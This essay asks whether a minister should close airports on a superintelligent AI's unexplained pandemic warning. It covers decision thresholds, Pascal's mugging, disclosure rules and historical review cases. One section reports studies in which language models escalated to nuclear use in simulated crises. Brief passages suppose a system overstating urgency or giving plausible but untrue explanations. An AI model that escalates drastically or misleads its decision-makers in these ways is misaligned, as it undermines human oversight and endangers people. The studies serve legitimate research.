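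It would help if the government published, before any warning, its estimate of the chance of such a pandemic, a range for the system's false-alarm rate and the evidence that would change either. If the false-alarm rate was between 1 and 10 per cent, a warning would put the chance of catastrophe between 0.9 and 8.3 per cent. Even the lower figure is nine times the government's original estimate, and the higher one is less than a third of what the system reported.

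## Do very high stakes justify acting before the reasons are shown?

Suppose the minister now puts the chance of catastrophe between 0.9 and 8.3 per cent. Governments don't normally do great harm to prevent something that will probably not happen. But 100 million lives may depend on her decision, and even a small chance of a loss that large can justify a harmful precaution.

### The probability at which acting pays

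To weigh the closure against the risk, she has to express both in the same unit. Suppose she counts everything the closure would destroy, from missed operations to lost jobs, as equal to 0.5 million deaths. Suppose also that the system is right that the closure would remove 90 per cent of the risk. If the probability of catastrophe is *p*, the closure prevents 0.9 × 100 × *p*, or 90*p*, million deaths on average. That exceeds the harm it does when *p* is above 0.5/90, or about 0.56 per cent.

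Her old estimate of 0.1 per cent is below this threshold, but 0.9 per cent is above it. At 0.9 per cent, the closure would prevent 0.81 million deaths on average and cause 0.5 million. It would be unnecessary more than 99 times in 100, but a government that always followed this rule would lose fewer lives in the long run, provided its figures were right.

### Closing at once or testing first

She could also look for more evidence before choosing between closing the airports and doing nothing. Suppose a reliable test, such as a search for antibodies in stored blood, would take a week, and the delay would reduce the closure's benefit by 5 per cent.

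1. If she closes at once, she prevents 90*p* − 0.5 million deaths on average, after subtracting the closure's cost.
2. If she tests first, she closes only if the threat is real. The closure then prevents 85.5 million deaths instead of 90 million, and costs 0.5 million, which leaves 85 million. The average gain is therefore 85*p*.

The lost week matters more than the likely waste of a needless closure when *p* is above 10 per cent, and less when *p* is below that.

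| Probability of catastrophe | Close at once (millions of deaths avoided) | Test first (millions of deaths avoided) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9% | 0.31 | 0.77 |
| 8.3% | 6.97 | 7.06 |
| 15% | 13.00 | 12.75 |

If the risk is 0.9 per cent, testing first is clearly better. At 8.3 per cent, the difference is so small that a modest error in the inputs could reverse it. If she gives the system's argument an even chance of being sound, and so puts the risk at 15 per cent, she should close at once.

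Both thresholds depend on the cost, the delay and the assumed effect of the closure:

| Assumption changed | Closing beats doing nothing above | Closing at once beats testing first above |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.56% | 10% |
| The closure costs 2 million deaths | 2.2% | 31% |
| The delay loses 1% of the benefit | 0.56% | 36% |
| The delay loses 20% of the benefit | 0.56% | 2.7% |
| The closure removes 45% of the risk | 1.1% | 18% |

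The harm caused by delay therefore matters a great deal, and a system could claim that every hour counted in order to get the airports closed. The minister should ask her own epidemiologists to check that claim. They might find that 5 per cent is too low. If infections doubled every four days, more than three times as many people would be infected after a week.

The test also has to be accurate. If it missed one real threat in ten, the average gain from testing first would fall to 76.5*p*, and closing at once would be better at any probability above 3.7 per cent.

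### Closing for one week

The minister could also close the airports during the test and reopen them if it finds nothing. Suppose the first week of closure would do harm equivalent to 0.1 million deaths, out of the total of 0.5 million, because cancelled operations hurt people immediately but most airlines can survive a week without passengers. Her average gain would then be (89.6*p* − 0.1) million. At 8.3 per cent, the gain is 7.34 million, which is better than either of the other choices. At 0.9 per cent, it is 0.71 million, so she should still test with the airports open.

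On these figures, a one-week closure is always better than committing herself to six months, because it saves 0.4 million if the threat turns out not to be real. It also lets her change her mind and keeps most of the airlines in business. Less disruptive steps could come even earlier. For instance, testing passengers on arrival would slow the pathogen a little and might show whether it exists.

Officials who had temporarily closed the airports might be afraid to reopen them after an unclear test result, so the order should expire after a week unless the test is positive. The harm from frequent false warnings would also add up, since five needless one-week closures would do as much harm as the full six months. Some interventions cannot be tried temporarily. A government could not recall a vaccine that spreads from person to person, even if it had released it in only one town.

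### Pascal's mugging

If the minister acts whenever the expected benefit exceeds the cost, anyone can control her by claiming that enough is at stake. The threshold of 0.56 per cent is based on 100 million deaths. If the system claimed that the pathogen would kill all eight billion people, the threshold would fall to about 1 in 14,000. The system could also count everyone who would otherwise be born. *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything* (Häggström, 2025) cites Bostrom's conservative estimate of 10¹⁶ future people, which would lower the threshold to about 1 in 18 billion. The minister could hardly put the probability of any warning being true below that, so her rule would require her to act.

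The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky named this problem Pascal's mugging in 2007. In his version, a mugger threatens to kill an astronomical number of people (EA Forum, *Pascal's mugging*). Bostrom's *Pascal's mugging* (2009) replaces the threat with a promise. An unarmed mugger tells the philosopher Blaise Pascal that he has magical powers and will reward him for his wallet. Pascal puts the chance that the mugger has these powers and will keep his word at one in 10 quadrillion. The wallet is worth one happy day to Pascal, so the mugger offers him 1,000 quadrillion. The expected value of the offer is 100 happy days, and Pascal, who always maximises expected happiness, hands over the wallet.

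One reply is that bigger promises deserve less belief. Early in the dialogue, Pascal says he might put the chance of being repaid 100 livres at 1 in 1,000, but the chance of being repaid 20,000 much lower. Baumann (2009), in *Counting on numbers*, notes that the mugger doesn't object to this. The economist Robin Hanson proposed a general rule of this kind, a "leverage penalty", which gives a claim a lower probability the more people it says one person can affect. According to Wikipedia's *Pascal's mugging*, Yudkowsky objected that the penalty could lead people to dismiss claims that were probable enough to act on. This is a serious problem for a health minister, whose decisions may really affect millions of lives, because a large enough penalty would make her ignore even positive blood tests.

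She could instead ignore every probability below some cut-off. That would defeat the mugger, but any cut-off is arbitrary, and small risks add up. A government that ignored 200 independent threats, each with a 0.4 per cent chance of occurring, would have a 55 per cent chance of suffering at least one.

Another option is to cap how much any outcome can matter, so that a bigger promise can't always make up for a smaller probability. Bostrom's Pascal has no such cap, and values 2,000 happy days exactly twice as much as 1,000. But extra deaths would hardly count near the cap, so the minister might treat a pandemic that killed eight billion people as barely worse than one that killed seven billion.

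The forum post *Pascal's Mugging as an epistemic problem* argues that people can escape the version of the mugging that involves a threat by committing in advance to ignore all blackmail. That commitment doesn't work against Bostrom's mugger, because he offers a trade, and it doesn't help the minister, because a system that warns of a pathogen is not threatening to release it.

*Planning for Pascal's Mugging* (Russell, 2022) continues the story with a friend who advises Pascal to allow for mistakes in his own calculation of expected utility. This advice suits the minister, whose figure of 0.5 million deaths is only a rough guess. Less absurd stories can cause trouble too. In *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again*, the mugger wants a pint of beer and argues from plausible facts about humanity's long-term future, without appealing to magic.

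At a probability of 0.9 or 8.3 per cent, the travel-closure warning is not a Pascal's mugging, since people insure their houses against less likely fires. It would become one if the minister kept the same probability however many deaths the system predicted, because the system could then always get her to act by predicting more. She should be as suspicious of the death toll as of the probability, and should not assume that a false-alarm rate measured on warnings of 10,000 deaths also holds for warnings of eight billion. She can also protect herself with an easy test, as Pascal could have done by asking for a small piece of magic before he gave up his wallet.

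### When the remedy could be a catastrophe

"Better safe than sorry" is no guide when the precaution might itself kill millions, because a rule against risking any catastrophe would forbid the minister both to close the airports and to leave them open. If there were a 1 per cent chance that the closure would set off shortages and then a war that killed 100 million people, this would add 1 million deaths to the closure's expected harm and raise the threshold for acting from 0.56 to 1.7 per cent. With a 5 per cent chance of such a war, the threshold would be 6.1 per cent.

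The system might reply that the chance of such a war is only one in a million. But Ord and colleagues showed that doubt about an argument raises very low estimates. If the minister gives this argument an even chance of being sound, and puts the risk of war at 0.1 per cent if it isn't, her overall estimate of the risk is 0.05 per cent, or 50,000 deaths on average. Her doubt multiplies the system's estimate of the danger from the closure by 500, while halving its estimate of the danger from the pathogen.

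Häggström describes how, before the first nuclear test in July 1945, some of the physicists building the bomb wondered whether the explosion might ignite the atmosphere and end life on Earth. Three of them investigated and thought it very unlikely. The test went ahead, and their report, dated 1946, still called further work "highly desirable".

### When any one government can act

Suppose ten governments have superintelligent systems, and each system recommends releasing the vaccine that spreads from person to person. Any one of the governments could release it alone. If the vaccine would do more harm than good, and each government has an independent 10 per cent chance of misjudging this, the chance that at least one releases it is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65 per cent.

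In 2016 Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg named this problem the unilateralist's curse. It can arise even if all ten governments mean well, because the one that most overestimates the benefit decides for everybody. The three philosophers propose that each actor give weight to the others' judgement, so a government about to act should ask why nine others with similar evidence have not.

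The governments could also agree to release the vaccine only if at least six were in favour. The chance of a mistaken release would then fall from 65 per cent to about 1 in 7,000. But this would not help if all ten relied on copies of the same system, because a single false warning could mislead them all.

If an action requires everyone's cooperation, the danger is reversed, because one mistaken refusal can block a justified action. Suppose the travel closure is justified but works only if all ten countries take part. If each has an independent 10 per cent chance of wrongly refusing, the closure has about a 65 per cent chance of failing.

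Risks that seem acceptable separately can also add up across many actors. Häggström notes that the computer scientist Scott Aaronson would accept up to a 2 per cent chance that AI development will cause human extinction. Häggström warns against applying that limit to each new AI model separately, because a few dozen releases at that risk would more likely than not cause extinction. Governments that each accepted a 2 per cent risk from their own emergency measures would make the same mistake.

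### What the sum leaves out

Häggström imagines a taxi driver who offers to jump a rising drawbridge, which would save five minutes but have a 1 per cent chance of killing everyone in the car. The driver at least asks his passengers, but the minister cannot ask everyone the closure would harm. No government could close an airport if each of those people had a veto. The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson thinks it is wrong to speak of informed consent when people have no veto, since they cannot opt out. Häggström concludes that decisions on this scale need democratic consent from well-informed voters. Voters could hardly give it within a week, but a parliament could decide in advance what evidence would justify which measures and who may order them.

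In the expected-loss sum, every death counts equally, regardless of who dies or why. But the patients who would miss operations are mostly not the people the closure would save, and they could fairly ask why they should be harmed to protect others. Many people also think it is worse to cause a death than to fail to prevent one. Compensation would make the closure fairer to people who lost their jobs, but it could not help a patient who had died.

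Some acts may be wrong however many deaths they are expected to prevent. If killing the first hundred infected passengers were the surest way to stop the pathogen, it might minimise expected deaths, but a decent government would still refuse to do it. Refusing to close airports is harder to defend on moral grounds, because governments already restrict travel for much smaller dangers. The moral objections to a closure are better reasons to limit it and compensate the people it harms than to rule it out.

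### Language models in simulated crises

The minister might ask the system itself to weigh all this. Researchers have studied whether current language models, which are far less capable, recommend or choose drastic action in simulated crises. In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) had copies of the same model run eight imaginary countries for 14 simulated days, choosing from 27 actions that ranged from trade talks to nuclear attack. All five models tested escalated in ways that were hard to predict, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons.

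*Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) compared how national security experts and language models responded to a fictional crisis between the United States and China. The 214 experts worked in 48 teams, and three OpenAI models simulated similar teams. GPT-3.5 chose 16 of the 21 possible actions about as often as the experts did, but the newer GPT-4o matched them on only nine. Some of the models' choices were more aggressive than the experts'. Describing the simulated players as pacifists or as "aggressive sociopaths" made no significant difference.

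Deadlines may make models more willing to take drastic action. In *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026), three models played the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games. Tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for the battlefield, appeared in 95 per cent of the games, and no model chose any of the eight available concessions. GPT-5.2 used such weapons in 17 per cent of its open-ended games but in every game with a deadline. The games with deadlines also had different scenarios, so Payne could not fully separate the effects of the two. All-out nuclear war occurred only three times, twice because the simulation randomly made a model's chosen action more severe.

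Models appear more cautious when they advise on separate decisions, but their advice is inconsistent. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) asked eight models to advise real countries in 76 crisis scenarios, with each question put to each model five times. Depending on the model, they recommended threatening or using nuclear weapons in 8 to 23 per cent of answers, and recommended use in under 2 per cent. A model's five answers all agreed on only 43 per cent of the questions, and on 24 per cent it recommended a nuclear option in some answers but not in others.

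Jensen and colleagues also added sentences describing a threat to the country's survival and a possible strategic nuclear strike. This made three of the eight models recommend nuclear options 4 to 8 percentage points more often. A model might reasonably change its advice when a country's survival is at risk, but not when the question is identical.

Even the language of the question can change a model's recommendation. In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, Touchent (2026) asked nine models whether an imaginary country should destroy an opponent that could not retaliate. When the country was already winning easily, Claude Sonnet 4.6 recommended a launch in 40 per cent of the English runs and in none of the Japanese ones. Five other models recommended launching in at least 68 per cent of runs in every scenario and language. But Touchent designed the game so that launching guaranteed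 victory, told the models that their leaders expected them to win, and never mentioned civilians.

Simple instructions can make a model less aggressive. Elbaum and Panter (2025), in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, repeated part of Rivera and colleagues' game with one small model. Asking it to think about de-escalation cut its average escalation score by 57 per cent, and making its answers less random cut it by 48 per cent. They conclude that calls to restrict such models in national security are premature. But an operator could presumably make a model's advice more aggressive just as easily.

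These experiments can't show how often real advice would be too drastic. The crises were artificial and usually had no correct answer to compare with the models' choices. Jensen and colleagues also had no human answers for comparison, and they warn that their findings apply only to the model versions they tested. Their multiple-choice format had no option to ask for more information, so a model could not recommend testing first.

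## Should disclosure be required before anyone defers?

The minister can collect new samples herself, but only the system's operator can show her the calculation. Under a strict disclosure rule, she could not intervene drastically on the basis of the system's estimate until people outside the company could examine the system's model and inputs. She could still raise her own estimate of the risk and test sewage at every airport, but she could not close the airports for six months.

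The rule's strictness depends on what "examine" means. If access is enough, an operator can comply by handing over files that nobody can follow. If examiners must understand the whole calculation, the rule may permanently rule out deferring, since the system's model may depend on concepts that people lack. A more workable version would require that examiners be able to trace the estimate to its main premises and test them.

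### Who would see what?

The operator could open the calculation to everybody, to a few appointed examiners, or to nobody while still supplying certificates about it.

| Grade of disclosure | Who sees the model and data | What it might expose in the travel-closure example | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public | Anyone | A technician abroad recognises a batch of chemicals that she knows to be contaminated | Somebody could use the genetic sequence to build the pathogen |
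| Appointed examiners | A few cleared specialists | One laboratory's samples account for most of the 30 per cent | Everyone else has to trust the examiners |
| Certificates only | Nobody outside the company | The operator altered the system's answer | The samples could still be contaminated |

The operator can disclose different parts of the calculation to different degrees. It could publish the list of sewage plants, show the genetic sequence only to cleared virologists, and prove cryptographically that it had not changed the model. Examiners would be less useful if they depended on the operator for everything they saw, so Park proposes public institutions with their own access to models, data and experiments.

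### Reasons to insist

Disclosure lets outsiders find mistakes. If each qualified reader has an independent 2 per cent chance of noticing a particular flaw, ten readers have an 18 per cent chance of finding it between them, and 200 have a 98 per cent chance. Real readers are less independent, because people with the same training tend to look in the same places, so it helps to choose readers from different fields.

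Disclosure also lets people contest a decision. If an airline knew the closure was based on the premise that people stay contagious for ten days, it could commission its own study to test that. Disclosing the premises also makes blame easier to assign. A minister who acted on the estimate alone could say the system had misled her, and the operator could say it had only passed on the system's answer. If she had received the premises in writing, a parliamentary inquiry could ask which of them she had checked.

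Another argument for disclosure would hold even if the system never made a mistake. In *Democratic Authority* (2008), the philosopher David Estlund points out that knowing better than other people does not give anyone the right to rule them. He calls the inference from expertise to authority the "expert/boss fallacy". A dietician may know what her neighbour should eat, but she can't order him to eat it. Estlund thinks political power is legitimate only if it has a justification that all reasonable points of view could accept.

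The system in the travel-closure example only gives advice, and the minister can follow it and still make the decision herself. But if she can't assess the advice and always follows it, she has in practice handed the decision to the system. Danaher argued in 2016 that government by algorithm, which he calls "algocracy", threatens legitimacy when people cannot understand or take part in the procedures that bind them, even if those procedures give good results. The philosopher Seth Lazar argues that officials who govern with opaque systems owe the community an explanation, because people otherwise can't tell whether the officials are using their power properly.

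Estlund also describes a case that seems to favour the minister. After a plane crash, a flight attendant orders a passenger to help with the injured. He has never agreed to obey her, but it would be wrong of him to refuse, and Estlund thinks this is enough to give her authority over him. A pandemic might give a minister similar authority over travellers. But the passenger can see the crash, while the travellers would have only the minister's word that there was an emergency, and she would have only the system's estimate.

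Not all of these arguments require public disclosure. A small group of examiners could find many of the errors. The people who have to live with the closure don't need the pathogen's genetic sequence, but they do need reasons for the closure that they can read and dispute. A certificate that the operator ran the right model doesn't give them any.

### Reasons not to wait

Doctors prescribe some drugs although nobody knows exactly how they work, because trials have shown that patients benefit. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (Lack, Tikhomirov and colleagues, 2026) describes the philosopher Alex John London's argument that similar evidence can justify using an opaque AI system. This is a good argument about a diagnostic program that researchers can test on thousands of patients, but a minister deciding whether to trust a system's warning of catastrophe has no comparable evidence.

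A sound warning might be impossible to explain. A government that insisted on understanding everything would reject the warnings it most needed a superintelligent system for, since its own epidemiologists might have worked out the simpler ones. Insisting on this would also give operators a reason to train systems to give simple explanations, whether or not those explanations were true.

Publication can be dangerous. In December 2011 a US advisory board on biosecurity asked the journals *Science* and *Nature* to leave out key details of two studies in which researchers had made bird flu spread through the air between ferrets. The board wanted the details shared privately with scientists who needed them, but officials had no practical system for doing this. The board changed its advice in March 2012 after reading revised versions, and both papers appeared that year. A government that expects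 warnings about pathogens would benefit from choosing and clearing its examiners in advance.

Examination also takes time, and a pandemic could begin before the examiners finish. That is a better reason for temporary measures during the examination than for a six-month closure without any examination.

The hardest case is a calculation that nobody can understand even with full access. The minister can still require the raw observations and predictions that her officials can test, and treat a refusal to provide them as a reason to doubt the warning.

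### Does seeing the reasoning help people judge it?

Disclosure could do harm if it made people trust a warning more without helping them tell whether it was sound. In 2021 Gagan Bansal and colleagues asked people to judge reviews and answer law-school admission questions with an AI system's help. When the system explained its answers, people were more likely to accept them, whether right or wrong, and the explanations did not improve the accuracy that people and the system achieved together.

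In a November 2026 paper, Lack and colleagues worry about chains of thought in particular. They argue that reasoning written out in steps makes a system look like a thinking being, and so like something a person could trust with a difficult judgement. They ran no experiment, and they do not claim that a chain of thought always makes people defer. People must also believe that the system knows more than they do, since they would not ask just anyone who can think to calculate a drug dose. The minister would have good reason to believe this of a superintelligent system.

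The paper's evidence comes from other people's studies. In one, some participants saw an explanation that contradicted known medical facts and concluded that the model "must know something I don't". In dermatology experiments by Xu and colleagues, explanations made lay people rely too much on the AI, while experienced doctors were better at resisting its wrong advice. People also seldom check sources. Fewer than 1 per cent of Google users who see an AI summary click through to a page it cites.

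Lack and colleagues conclude that developers and teachers should actively discourage people from asking models to give reasons for their answers. That advice goes too far in the minister's case, because a list of sewage plants and sampling dates gives her officials something to check, whereas a fluent explanation may not. But she can take little comfort from the dermatology result, because compared with a superintelligent system, her epidemiologists may be more like the lay participants than the experienced doctors. Even a faithful explanation would not fully protect her, since, as Lack and colleagues point out, a system can accurately explain how it reached a wrong answer. A disclosure rule should therefore require material that outsiders can test, and an explanation alone should not satisfy it.

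### A reactor study that nobody could follow

In October 1975 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) released the Reactor Safety Study, known as WASH-1400, which estimated the chance and consequences of serious accidents at nuclear power plants. MIT professor Norman Rasmussen and government official Saul Levine directed the three-year, $3 million project, according to the NRC's short history. Their team used fault trees, which trace a failure back to the broken parts and human mistakes that could cause it, and event trees, which trace an initial fault forward to its possible consequences. The commission said in its press release that a person living near a plant had a one in five billion chance each year of dying in a reactor accident.

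Critics attacked the study's calculations, and Congressman Morris Udall wrote to the commission with misgivings about the executive summary. In 1977 the commission appointed seven reviewers, led by the physicist Harold Lewis. Their report, *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues, 1978), called the study "inscrutable". The study was nearly a foot thick, with eleven appendices and no index, and readers who tried to follow one subject went from appendix to appendix without quite finding the answer. The reviewers thought that a serious specialist should be able to reproduce the calculations without undue hardship, though they admitted that people could disagree about how much hardship is undue.

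Lewis and colleagues could still check parts of the study without following the whole calculation. The study stated that if radioactive strontium leaked into a fairly small river, the concentration would stay well below the legal limit. Using the study's own figures, a release of more than 100 curies a day into a river carrying 13,000 cubic feet of water a second, they calculated a concentration ten times the limit. The study's staff had also defended their method with a chart of 50 failure rates that it had predicted to within a factor of four. The reviewers pointed out that these rates were for simple devices such as meters and switches, each with one crucial part whose failure rate was already known.

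Lewis and colleagues could not say whether a reactor safety study's probability of a core melting was too high or too low, but they were certain that the study understated the uncertainty. In The MacNeil/Lehrer Report's *Nuclear Reactors*, Lewis agreed with the interviewer that the findings might be right and that nobody had a way to tell. *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review*, which draws on earlier reviews by the electricity industry's research institute, argues that the results were optimistic by less than a factor of four at worst, and were most likely quite pessimistic. The two views are closer than they look, since Lewis and colleagues accept that an analysis can be hard to follow without being faulty.

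The reviewers asked for supporting documents that responsible outsiders could consult, enough time to read them, and a technical review kept separate from arguments about whether nuclear power was acceptable. They also noted that a very large share of the people competent to review the study worked in the reactor industry. A government seeking reviewers for a superintelligent system might likewise find that most qualified people worked for AI companies.

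In January 1979 the commission withdrew its endorsement of the executive summary and said it no longer regarded the estimate of overall accident risk as reliable. It told its staff not to base any regulatory decision mainly on the study's probabilities (NRC, 1979). It still supported wider use of the method and allowed staff to use the estimates to compare designs.

Ten weeks later, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted. A valve had stuck open, and operators misunderstood what was happening and cut back the emergency cooling water. WASH-1400 had identified small leaks and human error as important sources of risk, and Lewis and colleagues had complained that the commission's priorities did not reflect this. The study's ranking of dangers was useful even though nobody could rely on its estimate of the total risk. The minister might also learn more from the system's account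 of how the pathogen would spread than from its figure of 30 per cent.

### An earthquake forecast without its equations

The US experts who examined the Brady-Spence forecast had the opposite problem, because its author had written down too little. Brian Brady, a geophysicist at the US Bureau of Mines, studied how rock suddenly bursts in mines and believed that earthquakes followed the same laws. Hough (2010) recounts in *A Seismological Retrospective of the Brady-Spence Prediction* that by June 1978 Brady was predicting an earthquake of about magnitude 9.2 near Lima in late 1981. William Spence of the US Geological Survey supported him. In 1980 Peruvian newspapers learned that the country's Red Cross had asked the United States for 100,000 body bags.

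Peru's government asked for an evaluation of Brady's earthquake prediction, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *An earthquake warning has been discounted*. The National Earthquake Prediction Evaluation Council questioned him for two days in January 1981. Its members wanted to see his equations in the simplest possible case and have him explain how they led from the data to a date and a magnitude. He had published papers on his earlier ideas but nothing on the newest ones. He spoke about Einstein's field equations and "cosmological horizons" until the chairman stopped him because nobody understood.

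Brady eventually produced one simple equation, in which larger earthquakes had longer warning patterns. This seemed to conflict with his forecast. The pattern he had identified before a 1971 earthquake in California had lasted about eight years, but he was predicting a much larger earthquake in Peru after only seven. He replied that temperature and other factors mattered too, and one of the experts answered that this was why they needed the equation. The council concluded that nothing in the data or the theory, as he had presented it, supported the forecast, but added that nobody could rule out a major earthquake on any given day.

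The difficulty of Brady's work had impressed some people. Paul Krumpe, an adviser at the US government's disaster agency, found his case compelling and reported that several government scientists couldn't understand it. A newspaper later quoted Krumpe comparing Brady to Einstein.

The Christian Science Monitor's *The perils of predicting earthquakes* reports that the council's verdict did not end the alarm in Peru. When John Filson of the Geological Survey visited Lima in June, staff at his hotel said bookings were at about a third of normal. Olson and Olson (2001), in *Socioeconomic reverberations of earthquake prediction*, found widespread anxiety but only modest changes in behaviour and a temporary rise in insurance cover. Brady kept changing his dates, and Filson worried that if this went on, an earthquake would eventually match one of them by chance. The first great shock, which Brady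 had expected on 28 June, did not occur, and he withdrew the forecast in July.

The council had good reason to doubt Brady when he failed to explain himself, because its members were experts in his field. Suppose a seismologist with a sound theory would satisfy such a council nine times in ten, and one with an unsound theory once in ten. Failure would divide the odds that the theory was sound by nine. A superintelligent system with a sound forecast might satisfy human examiners only three times in ten, because its concepts would be unfamiliar. If unsound forecasts still passed once in ten, failure would divide the odds by only about 1.3. A contradiction like Brady's would be much stronger evidence against the forecast than the examiners' confusion. The minister should also have the system's dates and figures written down before the examination, so that nobody can adjust them later.

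### What the law requires

American judges may exclude an expert opinion that rests only on the expert's word, but they are not obliged to. In *General Electric v. Joiner* (1997), an electrician with lung cancer blamed chemicals in the equipment he had repaired. His experts relied partly on studies in which infant mice had received massive doses. The trial judge excluded their opinions, and the Supreme Court held that he was entitled to do so, because judges need not admit an opinion connected to the data "only by the ipse dixit of the expert", meaning the expert's say-so. An unexplained 30 per cent risk estimate from a superintelligent system would be a clear example of such an opinion.

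Federal Rule of Evidence 702 requires expert testimony to help the court, rest on sufficient facts or data, and use reliable methods that have been reliably applied to the case. A proposed Rule 707 would apply the same conditions to machine-generated evidence presented without an expert. National Law Review's *Machine-Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules* says this would close a loophole that lets parties avoid the test by submitting the output directly. National Law Review's *Ai Forensic Tools* (2026) expects hearings about error rates, training data and validation studies, which the makers of secret tools would be reluctant to disclose. But the proposal concerns reliability, so good validation studies might be enough even if nobody could explain the system.

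Proposed Federal Rule of Evidence 707 has poor prospects. The Justice Department opposes it, and the American Association for Justice, a trial lawyers' group, fears that it would cover routine evidence such as location data. Law360's *Key Details To Know As Judiciary Rules Face Decisive Votes* reports that the legal scholar Andrea Roth has suggested replacing "machine-generated evidence" with "computer-generated conclusions". Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) reports that the committee responsible decided in May 2026 not to advance the rule, leaving it more than three years from taking effect at the earliest. In June a higher committee sent it back for further study. Baker Botts' *Existing Rules, Emerging Changes* (2026) reports that experts who spoke to the committee on 15 October struggled to distinguish "AI-generated" conclusions from ordinary uses of software. Law360's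 *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes officials as "inching toward mothballing" their whole project on AI rules.

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation restricts fully automated decisions that have legal or similarly serious effects on a person, and entitles that person to meaningful information about the logic involved. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a credit score can itself count as such a decision if a lender relies heavily on the score. The regulation may therefore still apply when an official merely signs what a system recommends.

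In 2025 the same court ruled on a case in which a phone company had refused a customer a 10-euro-a-month contract after an automated credit check. It held that the customer was entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually used, and that a complex formula would not be enough. If the credit company claimed trade secrets, it had to disclose the material to a regulator or a court, which would decide how much the customer could see. The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, adds a right to an explanation of an AI system's role in certain high-risk decisions about individuals.

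None of these rules would stop the minister from closing the airports based on an unexplained estimate of 30 per cent. The American rules govern what a party may present in court, not what an official may rely on in an emergency. The European rights mostly concern decisions about particular people, whereas a travel closure applies to everyone and need not use any passenger's personal data. People usually exercise these rights after a decision, and by then some of the airlines would have gone bankrupt. A parliament that wanted disclosure before a drastic intervention would have to pass a separate law and appoint the examiners before any warning arrived.
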